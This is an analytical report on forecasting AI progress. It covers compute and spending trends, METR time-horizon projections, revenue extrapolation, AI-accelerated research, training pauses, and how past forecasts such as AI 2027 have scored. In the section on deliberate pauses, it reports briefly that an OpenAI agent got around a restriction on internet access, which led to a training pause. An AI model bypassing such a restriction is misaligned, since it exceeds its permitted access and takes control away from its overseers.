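| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

Growth in spending explained the largest share of the difference, followed closely by progress in algorithms. A thousandfold increase in spending takes 72 years at 10% a year and 15 years at 60%. Some forecasters argued that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for years. Others noted that extending an older, steeper trend would put a single experiment at $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the total budget of even the largest companies. The forecasters' own predictions were much more sceptical than the dates in the table. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave a median chance of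 under 4% that AI would become transformative by 2070, while the model gave 53% with their inputs.

### Money, chips and power for AI

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, whose forecast comes below, cite an estimate that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 each year. The money behind it has grown more slowly. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, 2026), and Alphabet raised its plan to $195–205 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, 2026).

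Computing power for the largest training runs can grow faster than spending if chips become better value or if a larger share of the total goes into a single run:

growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in computing per dollar × growth in the share used for the run.

If training compute grows 5-fold a year, capital spending grows 1.77-fold, and each dollar buys 40% more computing than the year before, a training run's share of the available computing power must double every year. A share of 5% would reach 100% in a little over four years. The comparison with capital spending is rough, because these companies also build data centres for their other businesses. But the share cannot exceed 100%, so compute growth that relies on raising it must eventually slow.

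Companies need time as well as money to get more chips and electricity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the largest operational AI data centre, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. If computing power at that site grew 5-fold a year and chips did 40% more computing per watt each year, the site would need about 3.4 gigawatts after one year and 12 after two. Developers can ease the problem by spreading a training run over several sites or letting it take longer. But power stations and grid connections take years to build, so a company may be unable to stay on the trend even if investors offer it the money.

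### A forecast with slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what a slowdown would do to METR's trend. In their model, an AI's time horizon depends on its effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing power, and ideas may become harder to find. If the compute for experiments keeps growing at a steady rate, algorithmic progress settles at a rate proportional to it. Training compute and algorithmic efficiency both then depend on the growth of total research compute, so

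future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth).

Growth here means the rate at which the logarithm increases, so halving it turns 5-fold growth a year into about 2.2-fold growth. In this model, halving it also doubles the horizon's doubling time.

Whitfill and colleagues took the past ratio from OpenAI's record for 2018 to 2025, when its compute and its models' horizons both grew roughly exponentially. For the future, they used OpenAI's own spending projection, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under that projection, compute roughly follows its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. They assumed that growth after 2030 stays at the rate projected for 2029–2030, and that computing per dollar keeps improving as before.

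With the slowdown, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success it arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. The delays are longer at higher thresholds because more of the climb takes place after the slowdown. For a single drop in growth,

delay = (original crossing date − date of slowdown) × (old growth rate / new growth rate − 1).

A slowdown in compute growth doesn't delay thresholds that AI has already reached. This matters because METR's newer trends are steeper than the one in the 2025 forecast, so AI reaches thresholds sooner on them. On the 131-day trend, for example, horizons reach one month in June 2027 and ten years in November 2029. If compute growth halved at the start of 2028, the one-month date would not change, but the ten-year date would move to the autumn of 2031.

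The forecast has the same weakness as a comparison of Wright's and Moore's laws. Compute and horizons both grew exponentially, so their ratio would look constant even if something else had caused most of the progress. Better models also attract investment, which pays for more compute.

Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on the date. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family use the same algorithms. When training compute increased by a given factor, the horizon lengthened by a similar factor each time. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently the models had used their compute. They estimate that ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

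That is useful evidence for the first part of the model, but it comes from only two families, and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. It doesn't test the claim that algorithmic progress depends on compute. The model implies that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

The largest models also gained slightly less than a straight line would predict. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for such diminishing returns, the projected delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% success grew from two years to seven. The slowdown causes a longer delay because each further step needs a larger increase in compute.

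### Revenue as fuel and as an anchor

Investors can finance AI companies' losses for a while, but revenue helps determine how long they will continue. OpenAI's annualised revenue was over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources for a figure of nearly $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). Anthropic's run rate was over $65 billion at the end of July, according to the single source cited in Reuters's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). The two recent figures total about $135 billion, less than a fifth of the four technology companies' planned capital spending. None of these revenue figures is audited. A run rate typically multiplies a recent month's revenue by twelve, so it is higher than the past year's revenue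 when sales are growing.

Progress charts can also plot revenue against time. The AI Futures Project began using revenue in August 2026 as one way to estimate how far AI still has to go. Revenue is an attractive measure because customers pay for useful work and because it doesn't saturate as a benchmark does. The forecaster chooses a level of revenue that would roughly correspond to the milestone being forecast, then extends the trend to that level.

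Suppose that level is $1 trillion a year for one company, and OpenAI's run rate was $20 billion at the end of 2025. With a run rate of $70 billion in late September 2026, revenue has doubled about every five months, and at that pace it would reach $1 trillion in the spring of 2028. *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times, 2026) had reported just over $40 billion in mid-August. A forecaster using that figure would have calculated a doubling time of over seven months and predicted that revenue would reach $1 trillion in the summer of 2029. The two press reports were published less than seven weeks apart, but the dates they lead to differ by about a year.

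Even audited revenue would be an imperfect measure of AI ability. It can rise because more customers adopt an existing model, and it can grow more slowly than ability when competition lowers prices. It also lags, because a company has to train a model before selling it. Revenue is better evidence of whether a company can afford its next data centre.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest reason to expect less delay from a compute slowdown is that AI could do more of the research itself. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicted in 2025 that compute limits would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and that greater investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss. It also predicted that once horizons reached tens of hours, as they roughly have now, AI research would be substantially automated, which would shorten the remaining wait for a one-month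 horizon.

In their main forecast, Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing power, not labour, limits algorithmic progress, so even a huge supply of AI researchers would not speed it up. In an appendix, they let progress depend on both, giving labour about two-thirds of the weight. Halving compute growth then slows horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff has grown only 1.6-fold a year, far more slowly than its compute.

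Automated researchers could make effective labour grow much faster than that. With the appendix's figures, if compute growth fell from 5-fold to 2.2-fold a year, effective research labour would have to grow about 8-fold a year to keep horizons on their old trend. That is conceivable if companies can run many more capable AI researchers each year. But running them also takes chips, and the formula assumes that labour can always replace experiments to some extent. If an idea has to be tested in a large training run, more researchers cannot make up for the missing chips.

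Company data suggest that AI has begun to speed up AI research, but they don't show by how much. Anthropic says that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic is considerably larger, a 1.9-fold acceleration with roughly 80% of it due to AI. Either AI also saves much time on work that people still lead, or METR attributes too much of the acceleration to AI.

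The research speed-up from AI could grow abruptly. If AI did half the work instantly, research would go twice as fast, and at 90% it would go ten times as fast. The remaining human work and the supply of chips would then limit the speed of research. A forecaster should include both a compute slowdown and a research speed-up in the simulation instead of assuming that they cancel.

### Deliberate pauses

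A company may also stop training even when it has plenty of money and chips. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, after an agent got around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

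A trend fitted to earlier models contains no such pauses, so its error band does not allow for them. A short pause makes little difference. If horizons double every 131 days and all progress stops for two weeks, horizons afterwards are about 7% below the old trend. If progress stops for a year, they are one-seventh of the old trend, and every later crossing date is delayed by a year.

The real effect of a pause can be smaller, because other companies may continue and researchers at the paused company may still develop ideas or prepare the next run. A pause can be hard to see on a chart of releases, because models that were already trained keep coming out and the gap appears months later. Someone who then refits the whole line will mistake a temporary stop for a lower growth rate, and the dates they forecast will be too late once training resumes at its old pace.

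Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts, which show how the expected path changes under different investment or diplomatic decisions. For pauses, a forecaster would give one date if training is uninterrupted and another if it pauses for a stated length of time, with the chance of each. If each year has a 20% chance of a six-month industry-wide pause, the chance of at least one pause in three years is 49%. The average delay, about three and a half months, matches neither of the two most likely outcomes, which are no delay and a six-month delay.

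## How forecasts read from charts have turned out

Few forecasts about AI are old enough to score, and most of those looked only a year ahead. Forecasts about other technologies go back further, so they give a better idea of how well people predict dates decades away.

### Forecasts of older technologies

Meng, Way and colleagues compared expert forecasts with simple models for six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021). The experts had given probability ranges for future costs, while the models extrapolated past costs against time (Moore's law) or production (Wright's law). The models predicted 2019 costs better overall, but both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology, probably because policies and market forces had changed the energy sector. Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts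 slightly overestimated progress, so a forecaster cannot correct the bias by always moving the predicted date in the same direction.

Other studies scored whether a predicted invention appeared. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that fewer than half were good and timely forecasts, compared with about 80% of those in computing and communications. Albright attributes the difference to long, steady trends in cost and performance in those fields, which forecasters could extend. This scoring doesn't separate whether an innovation arrived from when it arrived, since one that arrived in 2005 counts as a miss.

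For *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) had experts assess predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, and judged the overall accuracy to be quite high. Predictions about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than those about physical effects.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Longer-range forecasts were less accurate, and events came later than predicted about as often as they came earlier. Experts may therefore be more reliable about which inventions will come than about when they will come.

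The record for politics and economics is weaker. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. It also cites a later study in which experts forecast slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead and had a Brier score of 0.07. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Good scores are easier to get on things that rarely change, so this result is a poor guide to AI.

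### METR's projection for a working month

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which METR first published in March 2025, gave mid-2029 as its central estimate for when AI would reach a 50% horizon of one month on software tasks. METR chose a month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. The 80% interval was about two years wide and began in mid-2028, though the paper gives its end as mid-2030 in one place and mid-2031 in another.

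It is too early to check the forecast date, but we can check progress towards it. The second column below shows the horizons calculated by working back from mid-2029 at the paper's doubling time of 207 days. The third shows horizons growing at the same rate from that of OpenAI's o3, which METR put at 110 minutes in April 2025.

| Model | Central projection | Projection from o3's level | METR's measurement |
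|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.0 hours | 3.9 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.6 hours | 4.9 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | about 3 hours | about 6 hours | at least 16 hours |

Much of the early error came from the line's starting point. In April 2025 the central projection was about 58 minutes, roughly half of o3's measured horizon. A random-walk forecast, which starts from the latest value, would have put the one-month horizon at the end of 2028 and been only about 20% too low for Opus 4.5. METR measured Opus 4.5 and o3 on the same tasks, so the comparison is fair. The newer tasks explain only part of the larger gap for the two 2026 models.

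The forecast will probably turn out too late. Horizons were at 16 hours in March 2026, and would reach a working month after mid-2028 only if they doubled more slowly than about every eight months. Even on the paper's own trend, the slowest that METR has fitted, they double about every seven months. The paper also gave an alternative forecast based only on models from 2024 and 2025, which put half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026. METR had little confidence in that forecast because it relied on only seven models, but so far it has been the better one.

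A crossing before mid-2028 would fall outside the 80% interval, which METR had warned was too narrow because it left out changes in the trend. Such a crossing would not confirm the paper's practical claim that AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month. METR made that claim on the condition that its results apply to real work, and Naam's comparison with company records suggests that they apply poorly. In METR's November tests, models also did worse on tasks where success is hard to check. In one test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

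### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* contained enough numbers for its authors to grade it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. They included specific details, even unlikely ones, because working them out was useful.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means progress was as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast. Overall, the quantitative measures advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. The table gives some individual results.

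| Prediction for 2025 | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Flaws in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, may account for some of the shortfall. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

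The 65% also depends on how the graders combined the results. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while averaging the 15 predictions directly gave 75%, and the median of the 15 was 84%. The graders preferred averaging by category because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative than capabilities. That is reasonable, but the choice of average changed the result more than most of the individual predictions could.

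The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the AI 2027 timelines model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph the group originally shared, which contained an error. Matching an accelerating curve early on proves little, because such curves separate from slower ones only later. The same central trajectory reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Naam's conversion from the Epoch index put the best 80% horizon at about nine hours in October. Reaching 120 hours would take 3.7 doublings in under three months, so this prediction will almost certainly fail.

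Revenue, by contrast, has exceeded the forecast. The scenario had the leading company reaching $55 billion a year in 2026, and press reports from September put OpenAI near $70 billion.

In August 2026 the group graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and found that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, or about 75%. The rise from 65% does not show that AI caught up by that much, because the group had dropped its old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which it had predicted badly, and now graded public and internal research speed-ups separately. The group also reported that its largest numerical error was about how many Americans would call AI an important issue, and that China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

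A forecaster can turn a pace into a date by dividing the time the scenario allows before an event by that pace. An event that the scenario places 20 months after publication would come after about 27 months at 75% of the scenario's pace and 33 months at 60%. Kokotajlo used this method in August to predict an automated coder in mid-2027 at the higher pace and early 2028 at the lower. The calculation assumes that everything moves at one pace, although revenue, valuations and benchmarks had already moved at very different speeds.

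### The November surprise

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration, with about 80% of it due to AI, which makes AI's own contribution about 1.7-fold. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI's contribution had reached this level five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, which forecast the fastest progress, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%.

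They then moved their forecasts much earlier. Their main milestone was an AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than the AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In November, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

This judges one indicator at one company and does not regrade the whole scenario. METR said it would not be surprised by any overall acceleration between 1.3-fold and 3-fold. Infobae reports two of METR's reasons for thinking the estimate could be too high: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. A low starting rate would make ordinary progress look like acceleration. METR also thought the estimate could be too low if automating more research speeds up progress further.

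The result depends on models that outsiders cannot test. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that its rate did not change. METR's finding did not surprise him, but he says that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Greenblatt's forecast is easier to score than Zvi's lack of surprise because readers can compare its numbers with the outcome.

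Two weeks after METR's assessment, Naam came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the original scenario, arguing that it greatly overstated the length of real research tasks that AI could do. Both findings can be right, because Anthropic's index can rise twice as fast while agents at OpenAI and Google still fail at long, messy tasks. A company can also speed up its research with assistants that handle only short tasks.

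### One-year forecasts of benchmarks and revenue

A survey by the AI Digest provides the largest set of AI forecasts that can now be checked. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the outcomes.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
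|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, human reference = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

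The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, but the FrontierMath forecast was easier than it looks because OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had scored 24%. Anyone who answered after that had to predict a much smaller rise. The forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half, even though half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

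Ajeya Cotra came third in this survey and reviewed her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had recorded them on 13 December 2024, about a week before the o3 announcement. She overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She predicted that the three companies' combined annualised revenue would be about $17 billion, but it was about $30.5 billion.

Part of that error came from the starting figure. The survey gave revenue of roughly $4.5 billion for 2024, but a later estimate put it at $6.4 billion by the end of the year. Applying her growth factor to the higher figure gives about $24 billion, which removes slightly more than half the error. The rest came from faster growth than she expected.

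Cotra's median prediction for December 2026 was $110 billion, with 20th and 80th percentiles of $60 billion and $300 billion. The latest press figures for OpenAI and Anthropic alone total about $135 billion, so her median is likely to be too low again, though her range is wide enough to include the outcome. Her other medians were 24 hours for METR's longest 50% horizon and 169 for the Epoch index, which reached 167 in September with GPT-6 Astra.

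An older forecast of Cotra's, from her biological anchors model, was wrong about a different input, the rate of algorithmic progress. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's review of the model. According to the review, Cotra was about right on spending and the price of computing, but she expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year when the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between a 3.7-fold and a 243-fold gain in efficiency. Her 30% estimate came mainly from one paper about an old image-recognition task on which most of the easy gains had already been made.

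### Expert panels and Metaculus

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panels to forecast the best 80% time horizon an AI model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3 to 3.5 hours. On 8 May, almost eight months before the end of the year, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes.

The panels seem to have expected roughly METR's long-run trend. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of just over an hour in February, so their forecast of 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of December implied a doubling about every seven months. Doubling every four months would have given about seven hours. This miss is harder to blame on METR's shortage of long tasks than a miss on the 50% horizon would be, because three hours is well within the range of task lengths in its suite.

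Over the same period, the forecast date for "weakly general AI" on Metaculus moved later, and in late July 2026 it stood at 23 August 2028. Sarma and colleagues note, however, that over a longer period, forecasts using Metaculus's criteria for weak and strong AGI went from about 50 years away to about five.

Benchmark scores can rise faster than forecast while such a date moves later, partly because of how Metaculus defines the event. A single system has to pass a demanding conversation test, a language-reasoning test and a school mathematics exam, and also learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge from limited play. Record scores in programming or advanced mathematics do not count towards these conditions, and AI companies have little commercial reason to run the remaining tests.

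The forecast date also moves back as time passes. If forecasters think the event has a 29% chance of happening each year, the median wait is about two years. If a year passes without the event and they still estimate 29%, the median wait is still about two years, so the forecast date is a year later. Good benchmark results during that year might raise their estimate to 35%, but the median wait would then be about 19 months, so the date would still move back by seven months.

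### How much weight the scores can bear

Sarma and colleagues conclude that too few AI forecasts have resolved to check calibration, or whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. There is also less evidence than the number of questions suggests, because the questions overlap. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld rise and fall largely together with those on the other three benchmarks in the survey, so a forecaster who judged the general pace correctly would do well on all five.

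These short-range scores are also weak evidence about who is right about AGI. In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. Someone can predict benchmarks correctly and still be wrong about how much the benchmarks matter. Sempere adds that groups of forecasters with good short-term records have disagreed widely about AI's long-term effects.

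A short record also favours people who predict that nothing unusual will happen. In Sempere's example, a catastrophe has a 2% chance each year, so the average wait for one is 50 years. Until it happens, people who say 0% score better than those who correctly say 2%. The November surprise has the opposite effect. If METR's estimate is right, the acceleration would favour a forecaster who had given it a 20% chance over one who had given it 4%, by five to one. But events with a 4% chance happen one time in 25, so this miss alone does not prove that the August model was badly calibrated.

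Agreement between forecasting methods is weaker evidence than it seems when the methods share data or authors. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolations from time horizons, revenue and the coding speed-up gave nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident. All three used parameters he had chosen. The group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views, though they tried not to look at the results first. Several of the new extrapolations in November depended on METR's assessment of Anthropic, so an error in that assessment would affect them all.

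The measures used to judge a forecast can change after it is made. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risk categories in April 2025, which left the survey's question about it without an answer. Epoch AI raised the outcome for OSWorld from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its comparison, which increased the forecast's error from 6 points to nearly 13. The AI Futures Project's estimate of how much AI speeds up research is harder to judge because the group later decided that its figure for early 2025 had been too high. It had made that estimate before a METR experiment found that AI tools slowed programmers down. In late 2025, the group put the speed-up at about the level it thought AI had already reached when *AI 2027* came out.

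In an invented example, a scenario predicts that AI's speed-up of research will rise from 1.2-fold to 1.4-fold, and the graders later decide that it rose from 1.05-fold to 1.2-fold. Progress is zero if measured from the original starting point of 1.2, but 75% of the predicted pace if measured from the corrected one, because the rise was 0.15 against a predicted 0.2. One of the graders said in a reply on Second Thoughts that the February score for this measure was only 17% mostly because the starting point had been set too high.

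Grading vague predictions takes even more judgment. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public statements, marks this claim "mostly false" and adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. The programmer Victor Taelin's prediction, which the collection marks false, was easier to grade because he had defined his milestone as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he does.

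Many of the people who grade these forecasts also made them. The AI Futures Project chose which of its predictions to count, how to weight them and when to drop them, and it helped write Epoch AI's review of the survey. It has published its calculations and several embarrassing errors, so its gradings are more than self-promotion. Lifland's personal median for a superhuman coder was 2030 when the old model gave December 2028. He now thinks his own date was closer, so he still places his forecasts later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes. An outside grader would have to make the same choices about weights and baselines, but could make them before seeing the results.
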